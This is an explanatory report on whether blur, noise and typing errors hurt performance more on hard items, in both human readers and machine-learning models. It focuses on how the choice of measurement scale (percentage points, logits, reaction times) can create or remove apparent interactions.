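# How Noise, Blur and Other Input Degradation Interact with Task Difficulty in People and Machines

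## What do degradation, difficulty and interaction mean here?

Input degradation is any change that makes an input harder to perceive without changing the correct answer. Examples include static on a phone line, blur in a photograph, and typos in a question. People and neural networks both tend to do worse on degraded inputs. Since at least the 1970s, psychologists have asked whether degradation hurts performance more on items that are already hard, and machine-learning researchers now ask much the same about image classifiers and language models.

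A reader might see two common words, such as "room", and two rare ones, such as "crib" (examples from Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2018), *Effects of Aging, Word Frequency, and Text Stimulus Quality on Reading*). One word of each kind is in sharp print and the other is heavily blurred. Blur and rarity each slow the reader. The delay for the rare, blurred word might equal the sum of the two separate delays, or be longer or shorter. Geller, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect*, tested this with 432 people, who had to decide whether each word named an animal. The median response to a rare word came about 19 milliseconds later than to a common one in sharp print, and about 49 milliseconds later under heavy blur, so blur slowed these readers more on the rare words.

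### Degradation and severity

Reading researchers write about stimulus quality or disfluency, computer vision researchers about corruptions, and language model researchers about perturbations or noise. In this report, degradation covers all of these, and severity is how strong a degradation is.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard set of degraded photographs used in vision research. The set applies 15 kinds of corruption to test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The corruptions fall into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as pixelation. Each kind has five levels of severity, giving 75 degraded versions of every image. Reading experiments use simpler methods. Warrington and colleagues changed black text to light grey on a white background,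 and Geller and colleagues used two strengths of blur.

Studies of speech usually measure severity as a signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the voice relative to that of the noise, in decibels. In *Intentional encoding does not alter the trade-off between speech-in-noise perception and memory*, Robertson, Lansford and colleagues (2026) held the voice constant and raised the noise until the ratio reached −2, −4 or −6 decibels. At −6 decibels, the noise has about four times the power of the voice.

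Typing errors are one way to degrade text. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, illustrate four kinds with the sentence "Colorless green ideas smell furiously": replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key ("ideaa"), inserting an extra letter ("greenm"), dropping a letter ("Coorless") and swapping two letters ("furioulsy"). They measure severity as the number of typing errors relative to the number of words, and set it at 10, 40 and 70 percent. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed one character in 5 to 30 percent of the words.

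Degradation must leave the correct answer unchanged. A typing error that turns 15 apples into 16 apples creates a new question, and a model that answers it correctly will appear to have failed the original. Zhao and colleagues therefore introduced no errors into numbers, whether written as digits or words. Zhu and colleagues also tried adding "um" and "you know" to questions. This makes a question longer but leaves every original word intact, so it is a control for length rather than degradation as defined above.

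Severity levels are not comparable across kinds of degradation. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so they divide each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network, on the same corruption. Level three is a software setting, and how much harm it does has to be measured by experiment.

### Difficulty

Difficulty is how hard an item or task is when the input is clean. There are several ways to measure it, and they often give different results, so a claim about "hard items" means little unless we know which measure it is based on.

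Word frequency, a count of how often a word turns up in ordinary language, is the usual measure of difficulty in reading research. Its advantage is that it is available before the experiment starts and does not depend on the participants. However, rare words are harder only for some tasks. Readers in Geller and colleagues' study responded to rare words more slowly but recognised them better in a later memory test.

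Memory load is how much a person must hold in mind while doing something else. Robertson and colleagues raised it for half of their listeners by warning them of a later memory test and asking them to memorise each sentence while judging whether it was true. Those listeners judged truth somewhat less well, averaging 0.89 on a sensitivity score where zero is pure guessing, against 1.11 for listeners who had no warning.

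For language models, a common stand-in for difficulty is the number of reasoning steps. Zhu and colleagues compared GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, with BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a short passage. Llama-3.1-8B's clean accuracy (the share of correct answers on undegraded inputs) was 70 percent on GSM8K and 83 percent on BoolQ. Qwen3.5-9B scored 85 and 88 percent, so the two tasks were nearly equally hard for it by clean accuracy, even though they differ greatly in number of steps. Random guessing would get about half of the BoolQ questions right but almost none of the GSM8K problems.

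Other measures define difficulty by how well people perform. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) measures a photograph's difficulty by the shortest flash at which at least half of the viewers could name the object. For questions, researchers count how many people fail. Items that are hard for people only partly overlap with those that are hard for models. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), 67 percent of people correctly answered "lantern" to a Japanese quiz question, while GPT-4o often answered "torch". *The Shared Word* (2026) groups Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgements were correct. Most models did better on the puzzles that people solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models, solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgements got wrong, so that group was not especially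 hard for it.

The remaining option is to count how many models fail. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, starts from 2,665 questions and publishes the 1,696 that at least one of seven chosen models got wrong. This is cheap and needs no human volunteers. Mayo and colleagues object that difficulty scores taken from a model depend on its training set and architecture. A worse problem arises when that model is also the one being tested.

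### When a model's own failures define difficulty

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether typing errors hurt a model more on hard questions, and calls a question hard if the model got it wrong without typing errors. Accuracy then starts at zero on the hard questions, so it cannot fall, and at 100 percent on the easy ones, so it cannot rise. Typing errors will appear to reduce accuracy only on easy questions, regardless of their true effect.

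An extreme, invented case shows how large the illusion can be. A model has a 50% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, and degradation has no effect on it. On the clean run it gets 100 right (the "easy" group) and 100 wrong (the "hard" group). On the degraded run it gets about half of each group right. Accuracy therefore appears to fall by about 50 points on the easy questions and rise by about 50 on the hard ones. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

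The same arithmetic shows up in real logs. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, studied instruction files that coding agents can load. These files have nothing to do with blur or typing errors, but measuring their effect raises the same problem. They had 1,421 pairings of a task with an agent set-up, each run with and without the files. In 823 pairings, every run without the files failed, so none could get worse, and 365 improved. In 259 pairings, every run without the files passed, so none could improve, and 66 got worse. With at most three runs per condition, one unlucky failure out of three looked like a 33-point loss. Zhang and Long also tried a rule that used the score without the files to decide whether to load them. It seemed to gain 2 to 3 points, but it still seemed to gain 4 to 7 when they shuffled the labels so that the files could have no effect.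 On runs not used to make the decision, the rule gave no significant improvement.

Using other models' failures to define difficulty makes the definition less circular, but doesn't always remove the circularity. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that when one model's performance decides which questions stay in a test, the ranking of the other models depends on which model was used, and the test can be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained base. The *OpenTWBench* results are more reassuring, because the selected questions were also harder for a model that took no part in the selection. Qwen3.8-27B scored 72 percent on the full set and 59 percent on the published set of selected questions.

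Better remedies separate the labelling of items as hard from the measurement of performance on them. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models that judge other models' answers, and first built a hard subset from 245 items that at least one judge got wrong. Because this created what the paper calls a "circular dependency", it added 139 items that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven judges, had made harder without reference to any judge's mistakes. *Phantom Gains* (2026) keeps the model's own solve rate as the measure, but selects problems using 8 runs and then measures them again with 128 new ones. A degradation study also needs a new clean run for its baseline, because reusing the clean run that labelled the items would recreate the illusion.

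### Interaction

An interaction exists when degradation affects easy and hard items differently. It is a difference of differences, calculated as the effect of degradation on hard items minus its effect on easy items. The 2 by 2 table below gives invented reading times, in milliseconds, for the four words from the opening.

| | Clear | Blurred | Cost of blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 600 | 650 | 50 |
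| Rare word | 640 | 730 | 90 |

Blur adds 50 milliseconds for the common word and 90 for the rare one, so the interaction is 90 − 50 = 40 milliseconds. Reading down the table's columns gives the same number, since rarity adds 40 milliseconds in clear print and 80 in blur. Studies report either comparison. Geller and colleagues' gaps of 19 and 49 milliseconds are effects of rarity, so their interaction at the median is about 30 milliseconds.

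Now keep three cells of the table and change only the time for the rare, blurred word.

| Rare, blurred word | Cost of blur on the rare word | Minus cost on the common word | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 690 | 50 | 0 | Additive |
| 730 | 90 | +40 | Over-additive |
| 660 | 20 | −30 | Under-additive |

Additive means that degradation impairs performance equally on easy and hard items. Over-additive means that it impairs performance more on the hard items, and under-additive means that it does so less. In all three rows, the rare word is slower than the common one and blur slows both, so we can't tell which row is true just from evidence that blur impairs performance and rare words are harder.

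For accuracy, the effect of degradation is the accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy on degraded inputs, in percentage points. If degradation lowers accuracy from 95 to 85 percent on easy questions and from 70 to 50 percent on hard ones, the drops are 10 and 20 points. The pattern is over-additive in points because the drop is larger for hard questions.

In Warrington and colleagues' study, older readers looked at common words for 236 milliseconds in normal print and 353 in faint print, and at rare words for 271 and 417. Faint print therefore added 117 milliseconds on common words and 146 on rare ones, an interaction of 29 milliseconds. The over-additive pattern held across the study's three age groups. *Different Measures of Auditory and Visual Stroop Interference* reports a nearly additive case, in which listeners heard sentences in noise. Heavier noise lowered accuracy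 on a sentence's last word from 88 to 73 percent when the sentence made that word predictable, and from 57 to 41 percent when it didn't. The drops are 15 and 16 points, although this comparison is between two levels of noise, with no clean condition.

Psychologists care about the distinction because of an old argument about mental stages. If the mind finishes cleaning up the image before it starts looking up the word, a delay in the first stage should add to a delay in the second, whereas an interaction suggests that blur and rarity affect at least one stage in common. Findings reviewed by Robidoux and Besner (2017) in *Reading Aloud* complicate this argument. Poor print and rarity are over-additive when people read aloud a list of real words, but additive when the list also includes made-up words. The severity of the blur also matters. Under Geller and colleagues' mild blur, the median gap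 between rare and common words was 12 milliseconds, slightly smaller than in clear print. The labels can also change with the scale of measurement. *To transform or not to transform* describes three experiments that were additive in milliseconds but became under-additive when analysts took the inverse of each reaction time.

### Speed, accuracy and later memory

Degradation can change how quickly people respond, how often they are right, and how well they remember the item afterwards. Reports of a "cost" or a "benefit" often don't specify which of these changed, and the results can differ between them within one experiment.

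Geller and colleagues ran such an experiment. Heavy blur slowed responses, especially to rare words. It also lowered accuracy, but the estimated interaction with word frequency was close to zero and too uncertain to show whether one exists. In a surprise test afterwards, people saw words in clear print and said whether they had seen each one before. They did better on words that had been heavily blurred than on words that had been clear, an instance of what psychologists call the disfluency effect, but only when the words were common. Whether blur seems harmful or mildly helpful, and for which words, therefore depends on whether we measure reaction time or later memory.

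Speed and accuracy also need to be interpreted together, because people can trade one for the other. The reaction times in that study come only from correct responses, and the researchers excluded anyone whose overall accuracy was below 80 percent. Both are normal practice, but they mean that the reaction times describe successful reading and the failures appear only in the accuracy figures. The neural network studies described above mainly measure accuracy, so comparisons between people and machines have to use accuracy too.

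Degraded input does not always improve memory, either. In Robertson and colleagues' experiment, 49 listeners judged spoken sentences true or false. More noise made them slower and less accurate, and worse at recognising the sentences later in writing. The memory analysis counted only sentences that the listener had judged correctly, so missing what the speaker said does not fully explain the poorer memory. These two studies cannot show why memory improved for blurred words and suffered for noisy sentences, because the materials differ in too many other respects (print against sound, one word against a whole statement).

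## When does a larger drop on hard items show a real interaction?

In the earlier example, degradation lowers accuracy from 95 to 85 percent on easy questions and from 70 to 50 percent on hard ones. The drop in percentage points is twice as large on the hard questions, but the relative increase in errors is larger on the easy ones. Errors triple on the easy questions, from 5 to 15 percent, and grow by two thirds on the hard ones, from 30 to 50 percent. Statisticians define an interaction as a departure from additivity on a specific scale, as Satagopan and Elston (2012) explain in *Evaluation of removable statistical interaction for binary traits*, so a claim that degradation hurts more on hard items needs to specify the scale.

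A monotonic transformation of the scores, such as taking logarithms, keeps them in order but can change the gaps between them. An interaction that such a transformation can eliminate is called removable, and a larger drop on hard items is usually removable.

### Loftus's argument

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made the standard case for caution with an invented experiment on forgetting. People try to recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. One condition gives better recall at both delays and a smaller drop between them. Researchers would typically conclude that the better condition leaves more in memory, that memory fades with time, and that it fades faster in the worse condition.

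These conclusions are about memory, but the experiment measured the percentage of correct answers, so the researcher has to assume something about how the two are related. The weakest assumption is that the relationship is monotonic, meaning that more information in memory always produces more correct answers. This is enough for the first two conclusions, since a higher score must then come from more information. It is not enough for the claim about faster fading, which compares the sizes of two drops, because a monotonic relationship preserves the order of scores but not necessarily the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

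Loftus drew four possible curves linking information to accuracy and applied them to the same scores. If the link is a straight line, memory fades faster in the worse condition, just as the scores do. The other three curves flatten towards the top, so a small fall from a high score can reflect a large loss of information. On one of these, memory still fades faster in the worse condition. On another it fades at the same rate in both conditions, and on the third it fades faster in the better condition.

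Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, borrow an everyday example from Loftus. On a 100-kilometre drive, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, even though both are increases of 10 km/h.

The exception is a crossover, where the order of two conditions reverses. If model A beats model B on clean images and B beats A on blurred ones, no monotonic change of scale can undo the reversal. Additivity, like an ordinary interaction, depends on the scale. When both factors affect the score, drops that are equal on one scale can be unequal on another.

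Crossover interactions are unlikely in research on degradation and difficulty, because degradation almost always lowers scores and hard items have lower clean scores by definition. A crossover would require degradation to help some items, or hard items to overtake easy ones once degraded. Usually, every group does worse with blur and the hard items do worst. However small the p-value, a researcher who finds this pattern by comparing four averages has found a removable interaction, meaning one that rescaling the scores could eliminate.

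Loftus also considered an interaction safe when two lines touch without crossing, as when degradation has no effect on easy items but a clear effect on hard ones. Wagenmakers and colleagues put these interactions in a separate class, "borderline nonremovable", because they depend on showing that an effect is exactly zero. Failing to detect an effect does not show that it is zero, especially when scores are close to perfect.

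Wagenmakers and colleagues also checked whether psychologists had absorbed the point after 33 years. None of 14 introductory statistics textbooks mentioned it. They then showed plots of invented experiments to 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, and asked whether they agreed with a conclusion about an underlying mental process. Only four recognised that the interaction was removable. Some respondents came from a seminar on formal models, where awareness should be higher than usual, so awareness among psychologists in general may be even lower. In the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, they found 66 significant 2 by 2 interactions, of which four were nonremovable. For nearly half of the 66, they had to judge from the plots because the articles gave too few statistics.

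### One loss, three rankings

Suppose a person or model answers an item correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), where x is a hidden strength specific to that item and that person or model. Equivalently, x is the logit of p, ln(p/(1−p)). The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, uses this S-shaped logistic curve. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) applies the Rasch model to language models, with x equal to the language model's overall performance plus the item's easiness.

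Now let degradation subtract exactly 1.5 from x on every item. By construction, there is no interaction on the logit scale.

| Item | x, clean to degraded | Accuracy | Drop in points | Share of accuracy kept | Errors multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 to 1.5 | 95.3% to 81.8% | 13.5 | 86% | 3.8 |
| Medium | 0 to −1.5 | 50% to 18.2% | 31.8 | 36% | 1.6 |
| Hard | −3 to −4.5 | 4.7% to 1.1% | 3.6 | 23% | 1.04 |

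The medium item loses the most percentage points, the hard item keeps the smallest share of its accuracy, and the easy item's error rate grows by the largest factor. A paper could truthfully report any of these results, and its conclusion about which items are fragile would depend on which one it reported.

The drops in percentage points differ because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A loss of 1.5 logits lowers accuracy by the most points when accuracy falls from 68 to 32 percent, which are equally far from 50 percent. Harder items therefore lose more points than easier ones when clean accuracy is above 68 percent, and fewer when it is below.

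The direction of the interaction can therefore depend on how good the model is. For example, suppose one question is 1.5 logits harder than another, and degradation lowers performance by 1.5 logits on both questions for every model. A strong model that answers the easier question correctly 95.3 percent of the time and the harder one 81.8 percent of the time loses 13.5 percentage points on the easier question and 31.8 on the harder one, so the effects look over-additive. A weaker model, 3 logits behind, starts at 50 and 18.2 percent. It loses 31.8 points on the easier question and 13.5 on the harder one, so the effects look under-additive.

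The same shift occurs in real data. In the sentence-in-noise experiment from *Different Measures of Auditory and Visual Stroop Interference*, heavier noise lowered listeners' scores by 15 points on predictable words and 16 on unpredictable ones. In logits, the drops are 1.00 and 0.65, so the pattern changes from almost additive to under-additive, with a larger drop for the easier words.

In *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) simulated right-or-wrong outcomes from a logistic formula with two influences and no interaction. They then tested for an interaction with an ordinary linear model, which in effect works in percentage points. Across 10,000 simulations per setting, the linear model detected a false interaction at roughly the intended 5 percent rate when about half of the outcomes were successes, but far too often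 when the typical success rate was 88 percent. Larger samples made this worse because they reduce the uncertainty around a biased estimate without correcting the bias. Logistic regression, which works in logits, kept the false positive rate at 5 percent throughout.

Their algebra also predicts the direction of the error. If two influences each lower accuracy and simply add in logits, a linear model tends to find over-additivity when typical accuracy is above 50 percent and under-additivity when it is below. In most published benchmarks, good image classifiers and language models score well above 50 percent on clean inputs, so we should expect a larger percentage-point drop on hard items even if degradation and difficulty do not interact in logits.

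*Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on social network statistics, calls an interaction "mechanical" if it arises purely from the curve that converts logits to probabilities, and "conceptual" if it is already present in the logits.

None of this makes the logit the true scale. It is useful because a question's difficulty affects the logits for two versions of the question equally, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) relies on this to compare how well language models answer the same question in different languages, and the same subtraction would work for clean and degraded versions of a question. But the cancellation follows from the Rasch formula, which may be wrong. The two-parameter version described in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions* multiplies x by a number that varies from item to item and reflects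 how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If hard items happen to have larger multipliers, the same loss of overall performance produces a larger drop in logits on hard items. Logistic regression worked for Domingue and colleagues because they had generated the data with a logistic curve, but nobody can be sure that answers to real questions follow one.

### Floors, ceilings and guessing

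Multiple-choice questions add a floor, since a model that knows nothing still scores 25 percent by guessing among four options. The three-parameter logistic model, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adapts to language model benchmarks, includes this floor. With a floor of 25 percent, the formula becomes p = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + exp(−x)).

With this formula, accuracy in the hard row of the table goes from 28.6 to 25.8 percent. The drop shrinks from 3.6 to 2.7 points, and the share of accuracy kept rises from 23 to 90 percent. The easy item, which now goes from 96.4 to 86.3 percent, also keeps about 90 percent. By that measure, the switch to multiple-choice answers alone changes the hard item from the most fragile of the three to one of the most robust.

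Taking logits of the raw scores doesn't fix this. The logits of the hard item's scores, 28.6 and 25.8 percent, differ by only 0.14, while those of the easy item's scores differ by 1.46. An analyst who ignored guessing would conclude that degradation barely affects hard questions, although it lowered x by 1.5 for both items. The hard item's drop would also be difficult to detect. With 1,000 questions like it, and independent answers on the clean and degraded runs, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, and the true drop is only 2.7 points.

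A possible example comes from *LANTERN* (2026), a study of how language models cope with altered questions. Typing errors steadily lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but accuracy showed no clear trend on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. *LANTERN* attributes this to the complexity of the GPQA questions, which overshadows the typing errors. But a model near the guessing rate would also show no clear trend, because it has little accuracy left to lose. Testing a stronger model, whose accuracy on GPQA would have room to fall, could help distinguish the two explanations.

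Ceilings cause the same problem for easy items. An item at x = 6 falls from 99.8 to 98.9 percent when it loses 1.5 logits. A small experiment would not detect this drop, and researchers might conclude that degradation only harms hard items. Wagenmakers and colleagues created their borderline class because of this kind of false "no effect."

Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, treat floors and ceilings as the easiest part of the problem, because a researcher can often see scores bunching at the limit of the scale and choose a model that allows for it. In their simulation, a predictor had the same effect on two groups, but a ceiling on the measurement made the effect look smaller in the higher-scoring group. The false interaction disappeared when they used a model that treated a score at the ceiling as "this high or higher".

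Rounding scores can create interactions, and marking an answer right or wrong is a much coarser kind of rounding. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), on methods for auditing language models, starts from scores in which the effects add exactly and rounds them to whole numbers on an answer scale. Its test then flagged interactions more often than the intended 5 percent in 19 of 20 settings. The flags were correct because rounding had produced real interactions on the answer scale.

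Avoiding scores near the floor or ceiling reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Wagenmakers and colleagues regard floor and ceiling effects as the visible cases of a more general problem, which is that the curve relating the underlying process to the measured score can bend anywhere. Reaction times are a good example because they have no ceiling.

### Reaction time

Milliseconds may seem safer than percentages, because a millisecond is always the same length. But reaction times also reflect a hidden process, and here psychologists have a detailed model of it. In the diffusion model, a person choosing between two responses (such as "word" and "not a word") accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries. The drift rate v is the quality of the evidence, the separation a between the boundaries reflects how cautious the person is, and s is the amount of noise. The remaining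 time, Ter, covers everything outside the decision, such as taking in the letters and pressing the key. In the simplified version that Wagenmakers and colleagues use, the mean reaction time is

MRT = Ter + (a/2v) tanh(av/2s²),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. They set Ter = 0.3 seconds, a = 0.14 and s = 0.1. Suppose that blur lowers v by 0.1 on every word, and that a rare word has a v that is 0.1 lower than a common word.

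| | Clear | Blurred | Cost of blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | v = 0.3, 526.4 ms | v = 0.2, 609.9 ms | 83.4 ms |
| Rare word | v = 0.2, 609.9 ms | v = 0.1, 723.1 ms | 113.2 ms |

In the model, the effects of blur and rarity on drift rate are additive, yet blur slows the response to the rare word by about 30 milliseconds more than the response to the common word. An extra 30 milliseconds on rare words is therefore not enough to show that blur damages the evidence from rare words more. Geller and colleagues found an interaction of the same size between heavy blur and word frequency. This match is not evidence that the model explains their data, because the gap between rare and common words grew from 19 to 49 milliseconds in their data and from 83 to 113 in the model.

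Equal slowdowns can also hide an interaction. Wagenmakers and colleagues plot an invented experiment in which poor print slows young and old readers by the same number of milliseconds, but in the model the two groups lose different amounts of drift rate. This happens because saving 50 milliseconds takes a much larger increase in drift rate when responses are already fast than when they are slow.

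All of this assumes that blur lowers the drift rate. If blur only lengthened Ter, by making the letters take longer to encode, it would add the same number of milliseconds to every word and leave accuracy unchanged, so accuracy can help to separate the two explanations. In this version of the model, the logit of a correct response is av/s², or 14v with these settings, so the three drift rates in the table give accuracies of 98.5, 94.3 and 80.2 percent. The drift rate and the logit each fall by equal amounts from one step to the next, but accuracy falls by 4.2 points and then by 14.1.

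Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, point out that an interaction can be misleading even when the outcome is measured perfectly, if an unmeasured step leading to the outcome has a nonlinear effect on it. In their example of a five-kilometre race, early registration adds two training runs a week and having a running partner adds one. With a partner, late registrants go from two runs to three and finish in 25 minutes instead of 30, while early registrants go from four runs to five and finish in 22 minutes instead of 23. The partner adds the same amount of training in both groups, but seems to help the late registrants five times as much.

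Reading times are just as sensitive to the choice of scale. For Warrington and colleagues' older readers, faint print added 117 milliseconds on common words and 146 on rare ones, which is an over-additive pattern. As ratios, the increases are 50 and 54 percent, so most of the interaction disappears. If we convert the times to speeds, in looks per second, the loss is 1.40 on common words and 1.29 on rare ones, which is slightly under-additive. A proper analysis would convert each reading time before averaging, but the example shows how easily the same data can change from over-additive to under-additive when the scale changes.

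### Designs that can show a real interaction

Garcia-Marques and colleagues give a quick check for 2 by 2 designs. An interaction is safe from removal only if it is larger than the smaller of the two main effects. In the invented reading times, a common word takes 600 milliseconds when clear and 650 when blurred, and a rare word takes 640 and 730. Each effect is the sum of two cells minus the sum of the other two. This gives 140 for blur (650 + 730 − 600 − 640), 120 for rarity and 40 for the interaction. Since 40 is below 120, the interaction is removable. They also prove that the smallest of the three effects is always removable, even when it is a main effect.

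Wagenmakers and colleagues describe one solution, called matching, which makes one of the main effects small on purpose. To compare forgetting in older and younger people, a researcher first finds how much study time each person needs to recall half of a list, so that everyone starts from the same score. The researcher then varies the delay. If one group's score falls further, no monotonic change of scale can remove the difference, because equal starting scores stay equal on every such scale.

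The same could be done with degradation by showing hard photographs for longer than easy ones, until viewers name both equally well, and then adding noise. Matching is harder with language models. In Zhu and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5-9B scored similarly on GSM8K (85 percent) and BoolQ (88 percent), but only BoolQ rewards guessing. After allowing for lucky guesses, 88 percent on BoolQ corresponds to knowing about 76 percent of the answers, so the tasks are less well matched than they look.

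Testing more levels of each factor also helps. Loftus gives an example with invented percentages for two unnamed factors at three levels each, which can be read as three levels of difficulty and three severities of degradation.

| | Clean | Mild | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Medium | 65 | 50 | 45 |
| Hard | 55 | 35 | 10 |

The lines don't cross here, since easy items score higher than medium items and medium items score higher than hard ones in every column. Suppose difficulty and degradation simply add on some hidden scale. Easy items with mild degradation (70) score higher than clean medium items (65), so the gain from medium to easy is larger than the loss from clean to mild. Medium items with heavy degradation (45) score higher than hard items with mild degradation (35), so the gain from hard to medium is larger than the loss from mild to heavy. The total gain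 from hard to easy must then be larger than the total loss from clean to heavy, and easy items with heavy degradation should score higher than clean hard items. They score lower, at 50 against 55, so the interaction is real on every monotonic scale. If clean hard items had scored 40, the contradiction would disappear and a monotonic change of scale could remove the interaction.

Measurement theorists call this test double cancellation, and it needs at least three levels of each factor. The standard corrupted photographs come in five severities, so an experimenter would only have to sort the images into three or more levels of difficulty. With real data, the gap between 50 and 55 would also have to exceed sampling error. Dunn and Anderson (2024) supply a statistical test for removability in *The monotonic linear model*, and argue that the lack of one is a major reason researchers ignored Loftus.

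When none of this is possible, Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest trying several plausible scales, such as the logarithm and the inverse for reaction times and the logit for accuracy. An interaction that appears on all of them is more believable, though it could still disappear on a scale that nobody tried.

### When raw accuracy is the right scale

People who deploy a model care about how many answers it gets wrong, and for their purposes logits and drift rates are often a distraction. Suppose a company uses a model with the accuracies in the logistic table to read scanned forms, and some scans are blurred. For every 1,000 forms of each kind, blur produces about 318 extra errors on the medium forms, 135 on the easy ones and 36 on the hard ones. If the company can pay people to check only one kind of blurred form for these extra errors, it should choose the medium forms, even though the drop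 in logits is the same for all three kinds. Wagenmakers and colleagues object to treating an interaction in the scores as an interaction in the process that produced them, not to this use of the scores.

Rohrer and Arslan show both uses with one simulated data set, in which a company offers mentoring to reduce resignations among 10,000 employees during a pandemic. Mentoring cuts the share who quit from 4.5 to 1.1 percent among remote workers and from 46.0 to 32.1 percent among on-site workers. The reduction is much larger for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger for remote workers in logits and as a proportion of the original risk. A company that wants to keep as many staff as possible this year should mentor the on-site workers. But if it expects on-site quitting to return to normal after the pandemic, the logit result may be the better guide, because it describes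 the effect on an underlying inclination to quit, which might carry over.

The same limit applies to the scanned forms. The figure of 318 extra errors applies only to one model, one mix of forms and one severity of blur, and a better model could reverse the ranking. Scores meant to apply more widely, such as corruption error (errors relative to a reference network) and effective robustness (accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts), also depend on a particular choice of scale.

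A larger point drop does not establish a claim about mechanism, such as "blur disrupts the recognition of rare words" or "typing errors interfere with multi-step reasoning", because such claims are about what happens inside a reader or a model. Some psychologists have replied that they are only describing an effect, such as forgetting, and have no theory of the underlying process. Wagenmakers and colleagues answer that treating equal drops in recall as equal amounts of forgetting already assumes a theory, in which recall scores change linearly with memory, and that this theory is almost certainly false.

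They apply the same standard to their own preferred model. Drift rates may themselves be a nonlinear function of neural firing, so two effects that add in drift rate might interact in the neurons. Finding additivity in drift rates or logits therefore shows additivity only at that level of description, and extending the result to another level requires an account of how the two are linked.

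## Does degraded input slow people more on hard items?

Blur, dim print and patterns laid over the text slow people down in nearly every experiment, but whether they slow people more on hard items depends on the task and the other items in the list. Most of this evidence comes from psychologists testing the argument about mental stages, and their method includes a reason for measuring delays in raw milliseconds.

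### The additive-factors method

The American psychologist Saul Sternberg turned the argument about stages into the additive-factors method in 1969. If each stage finishes before the next one starts, the reaction time is the sum of the stage durations:

RT = T1 + T2 + T3 + ...

Suppose a reader recognizes a word in two successive stages, first cleaning up the image and then searching memory for the word. If degradation adds 60 milliseconds to the first stage only, and rarity adds 30 to the second only, a rare, degraded word takes 90 milliseconds longer than a common, clear one. This pattern is additive because the combined delay is the sum of the two separate delays. Mean times add in this way even if the stage durations are correlated, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Additivity does require that each factor affect only its own stage, a condition Sternberg calls selective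 influence.

When two factors affect the same stage of processing, their effects need not be additive. In a hypothetical example from *On the Additive Effects of Stimulus Quality and Word Frequency* (Yap, Balota and colleagues, 2008), the mind gathers evidence for a word in cycles until it reaches a threshold, which takes 10 cycles for a common word and 20 for a rare one. If degradation halves the evidence gathered in each cycle, the common word takes 20 cycles and the rare one 40. The gap between them doubles, so the effects are over-additive.

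If processing happens in successive stages, the durations of those stages add up in milliseconds, but their logarithms and inverses don't. *To transform or not to transform* therefore argues that raw reaction time is the right measure for testing this theory. But the argument assumes successive stages, which is the hypothesis under test.

### Digits under a checkerboard

Sternberg (1967), in *Two operations in character recognition*, had already used this reasoning to study how people recognise digits. Participants memorised one, two or four digits, with more digits making the task harder. They then saw a single digit for 44 milliseconds and pulled one lever if it was in the memorised set and another if it wasn't. The digit was intact in half of the blocks and overlaid with a checkerboard pattern in the other half. Twelve students, chosen from a group of 20 for their accuracy, each did two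 sessions about a week apart.

Reaction times in such tasks rise in a straight line with the size of the memorised set, as if people compare the flashed digit with each memorised digit in turn. With s digits in memory, the line is

RT = a + b × s.

The slope b is the time for one comparison. The intercept a covers the steps that happen only once, including taking in the flashed digit and moving the hand. If the checkerboard raises only the intercept, the delay it adds is the same however many digits are in memory, and the effect is additive. If it raises the slope, the delay grows with each extra digit, and the effect is over-additive.

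In the first session, the fitted line for response time to intact digits had an intercept of 371.7 milliseconds and a slope of 35.6 milliseconds per digit in memory. The checkerboard raised the intercept by 67.1 milliseconds and the slope by 7.6, so on the fitted lines it added about 75 milliseconds with one digit in memory and about 98 with four. In the second session, it raised the intercept by 63.7 milliseconds and the slope by about 2.7, with a standard error of 3.8, so the slope may not have changed.

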